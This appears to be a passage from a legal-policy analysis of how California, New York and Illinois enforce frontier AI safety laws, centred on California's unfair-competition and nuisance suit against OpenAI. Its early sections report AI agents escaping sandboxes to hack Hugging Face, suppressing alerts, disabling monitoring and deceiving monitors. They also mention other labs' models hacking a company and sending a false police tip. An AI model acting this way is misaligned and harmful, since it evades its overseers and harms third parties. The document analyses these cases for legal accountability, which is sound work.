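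OpenAI disputes this account. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

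### The two claims

The complaint's caption cites a Civil Code section on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

A business practice violates the UCL if it is unlawful, fraudulent, or unfair. An unlawful practice breaks some other law. A fraudulent one is likely to deceive the public, and the state need not prove intent to deceive. "Unfair" is the loosest category and can cover harmful conduct that no other statute forbids. Bonta's allegations about OpenAI's public assurances fit the fraudulent category best, and his allegations about careless testing fit the unfair one.

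A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta's theory, the more adventurous claim, is that unsafe experiments endanger everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from them. Cheng (2026), in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, wrote that the Hugging Face attack had done no serious damage, so the state will have to rely heavily on the danger of future attacks. OpenAI can reply that it has since changed its testing environments and monitoring, and that there is no need for a court order once a nuisance has ended.

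The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants civil penalties, restitution of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations, though it may be difficult to say what profit OpenAI made from testing unreleased models. The orders probably matter most. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, likewise reported that the state was asking the court to force OpenAI to change how it does business.

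### Why the state turned to older laws

SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or opening pages, or in the accounts by Boone, Johnson, Lecher and Xinhua. The state could still be borrowing SB 53, which means using a breach of it as the "unlawful" practice in a UCL claim, because a plaintiff can borrow a statute without citing it in the caption. But the penalties Xinhua lists are the UCL's, so the state does not seem to be asking for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

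LawAI, a legal research group, expects the state to use the UCL to enforce AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, because AB 2013 has no enforcement clause of its own. SB 53 does have one, which makes the choice of the UCL in the OpenAI case more surprising.

In July, long before the suit, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* offered a partial explanation when it concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The reporting duty mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the attack did neither. KQED added that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

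KQED's account of the exclusion may be too broad. The exclusion applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer, and only if the evaluation was designed to provoke that deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure how well the models could hack, and did not ask them to leave the testing environment. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them. The state could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to this attack, but it would have to prove both the deception and the higher catastrophic risk that the law requires for such an incident.

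SB 53's penalties for false statements and for not following a framework look like a closer match, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading assurances and of breaking its own policies. But under SB 53 he would have to connect each assurance to catastrophic risk and show that each broken policy was in the published framework. A promise to monitor experiments might be in an internal manual or a blog post instead. Without OpenAI's internal documents, he might not yet be able to prove a breach of the framework.

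The UCL avoids these problems. It covers misleading statements about any subject, and a defendant can't escape liability by showing that it spoke honestly and reasonably. Under the UCL, a court can also order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 doesn't expressly let the attorney general seek such an order. California judges have decades of experience with the UCL, but no court has yet decided what counts as a single violation of SB 53. A careful lawyer in Bonta's position could have preferred the UCL for any of these reasons, even if OpenAI did break SB 53.

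State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished. The suit gives some support to both views. The attorney general found a way to act against a developer, but SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, was apparently not the best tool for responding to the most prominent frontier AI accident in the law's first year.

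### What the penalties could come to

According to Xinhua, the state is asking for $2,500 for each UCL violation by each defendant. There are two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it is connected to. If every loss of control counts as one violation by both, the total for 80 incidents is:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The $400,000 is less than half of the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every twenty minutes. It would pay for only about ten weeks of the enforcement staff that the California Department of Justice said it would need for the law.

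The total penalty could be far larger if a court counted violations by the number of people misled. In a 1973 case against Jayhill, a door-to-door encyclopedia seller, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false sales pitch. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the UCL and a companion false advertising law, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted more than 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each.

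The table compares the two laws, assuming both apply. In the SB 53 column, each incident counts as one violation by one developer, and a false statement counts as one violation no matter how many people read it. The numbers of people are invented.

| What counts as a violation | UCL maximum, two defendants | SB 53 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 53 undisclosed incidents | $265,000 | $53 million |
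| Each of 80 incidents | $400,000 | $80 million |
| One false statement that misled 200 people | $1 million | $1 million |
| One false statement that misled 5,000 people | $25 million | $1 million |
| One false statement that misled 1 million people | $5 billion | $1 million |

The $80 million figure is unrealistic because most of the incidents probably didn't breach SB 53. The $5 billion figure is also unrealistic, because very few ChatGPT users can have read OpenAI's descriptions of how it isolates experimental models. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), and the state would need evidence of who saw which statement. A judge can also set the penalty well below the maximum, as in the Johnson & Johnson case.

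Penalties under the UCL therefore depend heavily on the size of the audience. A false claim in an advertisement can cost a company far more than SB 53 would allow, but one in a technical document that 50 specialists read would cost the two defendants at most $250,000. A concealed incident has no audience, so the state has to find a public statement that the concealment made misleading. SB 53 could be much stronger against concealment, but only when the developer is required to report the incident.

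Court orders and discovery pose a greater litigation risk to OpenAI than the likely penalty. A court could delay OpenAI's experiments or require outside checks on them, and discovery could reveal details of the other incidents. Private plaintiffs could then use whatever became public.

### Lawyers and technologists

The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. The Department of Justice's 2025 staffing estimate for SB 53 was also eight positions, but not all of those were for attorneys. OpenAI can presumably afford to hire more than eight lawyers. The state's lawyers may also be working on other cases, so the list doesn't show how much time the state is spending on this one.

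Complaints don't normally name technical staff, so their absence from this one means little. After the 2025 legislative session, Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. The Criterion AI, a website that covers the subject, later described an AI accountability unit in his office and a bill that would require the office to build up AI expertise, but noted that details were still emerging. It isn't clear how many technologists the office has hired, or whether any of them worked on the OpenAI investigation.

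The state hasn't needed much technical skill so far, because OpenAI supplied most of the technical facts. On August 26 the company published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Boone reports that Bonta also relies on two later disclosures. In October, OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

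Quoting OpenAI's own research makes the attorney general's suit cheaper to bring, but other developers' lawyers may well respond by advising them to publish fewer such reports. SB 53 would limit that reaction only where it requires disclosure, and it didn't clearly require OpenAI to publish this research.

The case will get more technical if it goes to trial. OpenAI may argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. The state would then have to show that the normal precautions were inadequate and explain what better ones would be. If the state wins, someone has to draft an order specific enough for OpenAI to follow and for a judge to enforce. "Keep your models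 secure" would be too vague, so the order might have to specify what an experimental model can connect to, who watches it and how quickly they must be able to stop it. Somebody would then have to check that OpenAI was complying, possibly for years.

The attorney general would have needed this kind of expertise from the start of the February dispute, since the office might have had to judge whether a model had long-range autonomy. That could help explain why the office took no visible action, but there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

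### Whom to sue, and when

The attorney general's office was on the ballot on November 3, 2026, two months after Bonta announced the investigation and thirteen days before he sued. The timing may only reflect how long the work took, since seven weeks is a short time to serve a subpoena, read the response and write a complaint. Bonta might also have waited until after the vote for fear of angering a rich industry. If he had wanted credit from voters, he would have done better to sue in October.

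Bonta publicized the case through a press conference and an announcement from his office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his weekly newsletter, in which he said OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety." The July attack had been international news for months, while few people outside the field had heard of the argument over the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex. This contrast fits the theory that public enforcers prefer cases that bring them attention. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the attack harmed a company and the release apparently harmed nobody.

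Party politics doesn't explain much about Bonta's investigation of OpenAI. Bonta is a Democrat, but Republican attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the attack before he announced the investigation. Eight other states had also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes those cases as coordinated.

Lobbying is harder to assess because a company's lawyers and an attorney general's staff usually talk in private. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or its rivals persuaded Bonta's office to leave anything out. Some of the pressure on Bonta was public and came from people who wanted him to be tougher. In May 2026, ArcaMax carried a report on a letter from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asking his office to investigate.

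In 2025 Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had reviewed OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which had grown out of a nonprofit. That September they wrote to OpenAI's board about the safety of its products, especially for children, and Bonta later said he found the company's response encouraging. He eventually allowed the restructuring under a binding agreement. Shopifreaks, again summarizing Politico, says the agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

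That agreement could have made Bonta more likely to sue, because it gave his office a relationship with the company and some knowledge of how it makes decisions about safety. It also gave him a reason to hesitate, because a suit alleging a reckless safety culture raises the question of why he approved the restructuring a year earlier. He sued both the nonprofit foundation and the business. The complaint's caption does not cite the agreement. Normally only the parties to such an agreement can enforce it, so if OpenAI broke a commitment in it, the public again depends on the attorney general to act.

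OpenAI's objection that Bonta singled it out has some basis. Meta said on August 6 that one of its models had accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press item on SHOOTonline, a trade news site. The item also reported that Anthropic had described cases of its models going beyond their instructions. On the day of the OpenAI subpoena, Bonta said at a conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but less than seven weeks later he sued only OpenAI.

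Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups brought their own UCL case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite incidents at more than one lab, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. California's investigation began two months before the groups filed, so their case can't have prompted it.

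Suing OpenAI first is defensible. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents over several days, the company had admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and the state says OpenAI refused to cooperate. A team of eight lawyers could struggle to sue five of the world's richest companies at once, and a ruling against one would serve as a warning to the others. The attorney general's office has said it is still monitoring the rest of the industry, so more suits may follow.

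But the labs differ partly because some have revealed more than others. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had none. An attorney general has less reason to question a lab that has published nothing. Nobody can require Bonta to explain why he left out the other labs, and only he can sue for the penalty if one of them has broken SB 53.

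## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois frontier AI law

New York and Illinois adopted most of SB 53's duties and also rely on an elected attorney general to penalize developers. New York added a specialist, developer-funded state office, which could supply the expertise an attorney general lacks. Illinois added yearly audits by outside firms, which could uncover violations that nobody outside the company would otherwise see.

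### How the RAISE Act changed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. The legislature passed an amended version that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, known in New York as a chapter amendment, to bring it closer to SB 53. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

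The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the entire 2025 text. As a result, 2025 descriptions of the RAISE Act often give penalties and duties that never took effect. The table compares the final text with New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it, and with the June version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

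| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | 5% of the cost of computing power used in training | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders against the developer | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and state homeland security division | Department of Financial Services |
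| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Clause on private suits | None | Creates no private right | Creates no private right |

The first draft applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so maximum penalties started at about $5 million for a first violation and $15 million for later ones. A developer that had spent $5 billion could have owed up to $250 million for a first violation.

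The final version also covers fewer companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. A startup that had spent $1 billion on training but had almost no revenue could have owed penalties under the June version. Under the final version, the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the startup would be exempt from them.

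The June version also banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The attorney general could have argued that a model was too dangerous to release. Under the final text, she has to show that the developer failed to publish or report something, made a false statement about it, or broke its own framework.

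The definition of an incident narrowed too. The June version covered thefts of model weights, models acting without a user's request, and critical failures of technical controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified. The final version uses California's definition, so a similar attack in 2027 might not be reportable in New York either.

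The final version made it easier for the attorney general to act against false statements. The June version penalized them only if the developer made them knowingly. Under the final version, as in California, a materially false statement is a violation unless it was both honest and reasonable.

### The attorney general's powers

Starting in January, New York Attorney General Letitia James can sue a large frontier developer for the same four kinds of breach as California's attorney general can. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

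The act doesn't define "subsequent". Take the earlier example of a developer that skips a promised test on four models and lies about it each time, which might make twelve violations. In California the maximum would be $12 million. In New York it would be $34 million if every violation after the first counts as subsequent:

$1 million + (11 × $3 million) = $34 million

The developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a court has penalized an earlier one, which would bring the maximum back to $12 million. At the June rates, the attorney general's reading would have made the total $340 million.

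The RAISE Act's final text lets the attorney general sue for a penalty. It leaves out the June version's express power to seek court orders but preserves remedies under existing law. New York's Executive Law already lets the attorney general subpoena a business and ask a court to stop it from repeatedly breaking the law. The attorney general could probably use that power to make a persistent violator publish a framework, but it would be harder to use against a developer that had missed one report.

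### Private suits and whistleblowers

Under the final text of New York's RAISE Act, nothing in the act may be read to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action". Wiley Rein's statement that the act does not establish a private right of action is therefore more accurate than a 2025 commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, which states that only the attorney general can enforce the act. California's law reserves its penalty for suits "brought only by" the attorney general. New York's act has no such wording, and it lets the Department of Financial Services impose some fines itself.

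The difference matters for claims under other laws, but not for the act's penalties, which no private person can sue to collect. A customer who relied on a false safety statement can't sue under the RAISE Act, but the act does not stop them from suing over it under consumer or contract law. The clause does prevent courts from inferring a private right of action under the act, as New York courts sometimes do when a statute doesn't mention one. The first draft left that possibility open.

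Accounts also differ on whether the act protects whistleblowers. The final text has no whistleblower section. The first draft had one, which covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. It would have let workers ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation and let the attorney general recover up to $10,000 per worker. Legislators removed the section before the June vote.

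New York's general whistleblower law still applies. It lets workers sue employers that retaliate against them for telling a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believed was illegal or posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers individual contractors, whom California's special protection for AI workers leaves out. But New York doesn't require developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, as SB 53 does.

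### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers, has a new AI office called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT has opened registration, and large developers must register by January 1.

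A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement that gives its addresses, its main owners and three people the state can contact. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. If it does, the office can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Wiley Rein reads the act as also letting the attorney general seek the larger penalties available to her for a missing statement.

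Registered developers pay for the office. The department divides the cost of administering the act among them "in pro rata shares", though the act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or based on revenue. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers paid equally, each would owe $1 million, as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. The act doesn't clearly let the department charge developers for the attorney general's lawsuits.

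A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers is the same as in California. Large developers must also send the same summaries of risk from internal use, but they must do so every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

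The office must review developers' incident reports, and may review reports from the public. It can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. It must "consider" sending them to the attorney general, but does not have to. As in California, these reports are exempt from public records requests.

The office can also make rules, including new requirements to report or publish information. It could require developers to send the office their frameworks, or to explain what they changed after an accident. A rule could make a vague duty specific and easier to enforce. If a developer didn't file a new report required by a rule, the attorney general could argue that the developer had failed to transmit a document required under the act.

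New York's AI oversight office would probably need a new law to require an AI "kill switch", because the RAISE Act's rulemaking section is about implementing existing duties and disclosing more information. Governor Hochul has suggested that the state could require such safeguards, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

Starting January 1, 2028, the office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. As in California, the report will present information about incidents in anonymized, aggregated form, and it need not include what the attorney general did with any case. But the office may recommend changes to the law and add anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could probably publish how many cases it sent to the attorney general and how many led to suits.

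### If the attorney general declines to sue

A well-funded office could fix much of the shortage of expertise, because its staff would read every large developer's reports and could learn to tell which tests are rigorous. New York can bill developers for the funding, while California's Department of Justice has to compete for it in the state budget.

But Spangler reported on September 21, 2026, that New York's office had just made its first full-time hire, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The act also gives the office no express power to inspect a developer's systems or test its models. Even an AI expert on staff could miss a test the developer made up if the only evidence is the developer's own summary.

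Even a skilled office can't decide whether to sue. For a breach that first comes to light in a confidential report, the chance of a penalty is roughly:

chance the office spots it × chance it tells the attorney general × chance she sues

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 50 percent, 80 percent and 25 percent. The chance of a suit is then 10 percent, and the expected penalty for a first violation is at most $100,000. If the office hired enough experts to spot every such breach, the chance of a suit would rise to only 20 percent. Better detection has a limited effect when the attorney general rarely acts on what the office finds.

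On November 17, the day after California sued OpenAI, James announced a new unit in her office called ASSET. It will enforce the RAISE Act, but Fingerlakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that it will also handle digital scams, privacy threats and, from June 2027, new chatbot protections for children. Scams and chatbots have identifiable victims who complain, so frontier AI frameworks could easily become the unit's lowest priority.

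If the office finds that a developer hid an incident and the attorney general declines to sue, the office can't seek the $1 million penalty itself. It can fine developers only for unpaid fees and problems with disclosure statements. A court would be very unlikely to order the attorney general to sue, and no private plaintiff could sue instead. The office could write a clearer rule, or describe the incident in its annual report without naming the developer.

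The office might do better by contacting California. The RAISE Act lets it share reports with "other governmental entities" and doesn't limit this to agencies in New York. A large developer normally publishes one framework for the whole country, so a false statement in it could violate both states' laws. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. One attorney general's refusal to sue would then matter less, as long as another was willing to.

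The office can also keep a case from reaching the attorney general. It belongs to a department whose head the governor appoints, while voters elect the attorney general. A governor who wanted to protect a developer could discourage the office from forwarding a report, but couldn't stop the attorney general from suing over a public framework.

### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

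Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state recovers penalties in a suit "brought exclusively by the Attorney General". The maximum penalties are the same as New York's. The money goes into a fund for the attorney general's office, which gives the office a financial reason to bring cases. This is a weak version of Becker and Stigler's proposal to let enforcers keep the fine, and it carries a similar risk that the office will favor lucrative suits over more important ones.

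Illinois also gives its attorney general better information than the other two states do. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and both must review the reports. The attorney general, who can sue over a reported incident, therefore doesn't depend on another official to share the report.

The audit requirement is the biggest addition. Every year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor that has experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on site and can restrict copying.

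The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general. Skipping the audit is a violation and carries the same maximum penalties as a false framework.

An auditor could catch a developer that advertises tests it never runs by asking for the results. A published report of a broken promise would also make it much harder for an attorney general to quietly ignore the breach, because reporters and voters could ask why there was no suit.

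However, the audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and public statements but not the separate section on incident reports. An auditor might still find a hidden accident while checking whether the developer followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but the law doesn't require auditors to check that every incident was reported to the state. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

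The Illinois act creates no private right of action over disclosure, but it prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report a violation or a catastrophic danger. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already lets employees sue over retaliation, to cover any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

The three laws compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
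|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Who can sue over disclosure | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Private suit over disclosure | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
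| Attorney general receives incident reports | Only if the emergency office shares them | Only if the DFS office shares them | Directly |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Agency's own fines | None | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Special section for safety staff, plus general law | General law only | Special section for safety staff, plus general law |
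| First annual report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The final text of New York's RAISE Act requires no audits, although Capitol News Illinois reported that the state requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.

### The missing argument over private suits

The public argument in Illinois was about audits. Capitol News Illinois named TechNet, a trade group that had also fought over SB 53's penalties, among the industry groups that objected to them. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk SLG. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, the suburban Chicago newspaper Daily Herald reported. They were evidently willing to accept audits and penalties of a few million dollars, but their support doesn't show how they would have reacted to a private right of action.

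The sponsors in New York and Illinois do not appear to have explained publicly why they left out private suits. The clause denying a private right of action first appeared in New York's drafts between March and June 2025, in the same round of changes that removed the audits and the whistleblower section. It may have been one of several concessions to industry, but the drafts don't show who asked for it.

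The Legal Examiner, a legal news site, called the lack of a private right of action in the Illinois act an important limitation. It correctly told readers that they could not sue under the act over harm caused by AI. But the act preserves existing rights, so someone injured by an AI system can still sue under ordinary injury law.

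## Two earlier California laws left mainly to the attorney general

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge how often California's attorney general will enforce it, but two older laws have longer records. The Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010, like SB 53, makes large companies publish statements about their own conduct, and only the attorney general can enforce that duty. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 gives people rights over their personal data. Before it took effect, the attorney general at the time warned legislators that his office could not enforce it alone.

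### A disclosure law with no penalty

The Supply Chains Act covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in California and have worldwide receipts above $100 million a year. According to the California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, each company must disclose on its website how far it does five things about slavery and human trafficking:

- check its supply chains for the risk;
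- audit its suppliers;
- make direct suppliers certify that their materials were lawfully produced;
- hold staff and contractors to internal standards;
- train the managers responsible for supply chains.

A company that does none of these things can comply by saying so.

If a company posts nothing, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. The act provides no penalty, so the most a court can do under it is order the company to publish the page it should have published already. The expected penalty is therefore zero no matter how often the attorney general sues, and only legal fees and embarrassment remain as deterrents. SB 53 has the reverse problem because it provides a penalty but no express power to seek an injunction.

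### Sixty-one notices and no lawsuits

The act took effect in January 2012, but the attorney general's office, then under Kamala Harris, took no visible steps to enforce it until April 2015. The California Attorney General's *Letter re California Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (2015) gave companies 30 days to send links to their disclosures or explain why the law did not cover them. The office also published a guide with model disclosures.

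Law firms disagreed about how many companies got the letter. Kelley Drye's *California Enforces Transparency in Supply Chains Act* put the number at more than 1,700, while MSK's *California Transparency in Supply Chain Act Update* reported about 100 letters, sent to companies picked from a list of about 1,700. The larger number fits better with the California State Auditor's *Tropical Forest-Risk Commodities* (2024), which says that the office notified the businesses on the list. (The legislature's audit committee had told the auditor to assess the act's enforcement as part of an audit about tropical deforestation, which is why the best account of it is in a report about palm oil and beef.)

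Over the next year or so, the office checked companies' websites and found 61 businesses that it believed were breaking the law. It gave them 30 days to comply or face possible action. A senior lawyer there told the auditor that the office had considered suing, but that all 61 eventually complied. The office did not sue in this period and does not appear to have sued since. It had not checked compliance again by the time the auditor reported in August 2024.

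The office described the result of its 2015–16 campaign as 100 percent compliance, but that figure can only refer to the companies it had caught. In November 2015, while the campaign was under way, CSRwire's *Majority of Companies Not Legally Compliant With California Trafficking/Slavery Disclosure Law* (2015) reported on a study by Development International, an evaluation nonprofit, which examined 1,504 disclosures and found that most fell short of the law. Some of those companies may have corrected their pages later, and the study may have applied the rules more strictly than the office did. But the results differ too much for the office's 61 notices to have reached most violators.

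Compliance was poor by 2024. The auditor randomly sampled 95 companies from the most recent official list of more than 3,100 and looked for their disclosures.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 59 |
| A disclosure that broke the rules | 16 |
| No website the auditor could verify | 10 |
| Full compliance | 10 |

Some of the 75 companies without a proper disclosure may have had no duty to post one, because the state's tax agency compiles the list from tax returns, which don't contain all the information needed to tell who is covered. The auditor also warned against projecting the sample onto the whole list. Still, the law requires only a single web page, which can say that the company does nothing, and at least 59 companies on the list had not posted one.

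The list also left out companies that probably belonged on it. It omitted 14 of 25 leading American retailers and manufacturers. More than half of those 14 had posted disclosures anyway, which suggests that large, well-known companies comply more readily than others, whether or not the state is checking.

The office gave the auditor several reasons for stopping:

- It had moved staff to lawsuits between California and the federal government.
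- In 2020 it considered a second round of enforcement and decided that other work mattered more.
- It believed that the list of companies barely changed from year to year, so a second check seemed unnecessary. In fact, the list sent in May 2023 had about 300 more companies than the one before.

None of these reasons involves lobbying, and the lapse continued under two attorneys general, Xavier Becerra and Rob Bonta, who belong to the same party as Harris. A busy elected official can let a disclosure law lapse without deciding to. Outsiders had trouble objecting because tax secrecy keeps the list of covered companies confidential. When advocacy groups asked the attorney general's office which companies were on it, the office couldn't tell them.

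The auditor noted that the attorney general's office had a stronger option, because it could seek civil penalties under the UCL from a company that gained an unfair advantage by ignoring the act. The office accepted the auditor's recommendations, which included giving it the power to fine companies, but said that doing more would depend on new legislation and money.

### Why consumers lost

The Supply Chains Act preserves remedies for violations of other laws, and consumers relied on that clause to bring claims under the UCL and two other consumer statutes (Faegre Drinker, 2017).

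In *Barber v. Nestlé*, decided by a federal district court in California in December 2015, three buyers of Fancy Feast cat food alleged that some of its fish came from forced labor in the Thai fishing industry and that Nestlé should have said so on the package. *Court Applies Safe Harbor Doctrine To CA Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (2016) recounts that the court dismissed the case under the safe harbor doctrine. Under that doctrine, when the legislature has considered a situation and permitted certain conduct, a plaintiff cannot use a general statute like the UCL to forbid it. The legislature had considered what companies should tell consumers about forced labor and had settled on a web page about their efforts, so the court declined to require a warning label as well.

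The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached a similar result by different reasoning in *Hodsdon v. Mars* in 2018. Robert Hodsdon had bought Mars chocolate and objected that the label did not mention child and slave labor on the West African farms that supply cocoa. The court held that, under California consumer law, a seller who has said nothing misleading must normally disclose only safety hazards or defects that affect the product's central function. Forced labor on cocoa farms does not affect how the chocolate functions. Hodsdon also argued that the silence was "unfair" under the UCL, but the court found too weak a link between the public policy against forced labor and a requirement to disclose it on the label. Similar suits against Hershey and Costco also failed.

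A developer sued by a customer over AI safety disclosures could cite *Barber* to argue that SB 53 sets out what a developer must tell the public, and that no court should demand more. *Barber* would help much less if the developer had broken SB 53, because a safe harbor protects only conduct that the legislature allowed. The developer could also cite *Hodsdon*, but that decision covers only failures to disclose, so it wouldn't protect a developer that describes safety tests it never ran. Its exception for safety hazards could also matter more for an AI product than for a chocolate bar. The private suits in these cases did little to enforce the act that the attorney general was neglecting. The consumers wanted facts about forced labor on the package, while the attorney general could have asked for the policy pages that the companies caught by the auditor had failed to post.

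### Becerra's letter

The legislature passed the CCPA in June 2018. The act lets people find out what personal data a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop the business from selling it. It took effect in January 2020. The attorney general could enforce it from that July, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or up to $7,500 for intentional ones.

Attorney General Xavier Becerra wrote to the law's sponsors on August 22, 2018, to say that it would not work as drafted. The law firm Hunton sets out his five objections:

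- The act required his office to advise businesses on request, and to warn violators and give them time to correct the problem before suing. Becerra said this made the office a free lawyer for companies that it might have to sue.
- Consumers could sue only over data breaches. His office would have to enforce everything else, and would need much more money to do so.
- Consumers who did sue over a breach had to notify his office first. He thought this wasted staff time, because a court would decide the case anyway.
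- The penalty clause tried to change the UCL's penalties, which voters had enacted by ballot measure and legislators could not amend by themselves. He considered it probably unconstitutional.
- The office had one year to write the regulations and no money to do it with, a deadline he called "simply unattainable."

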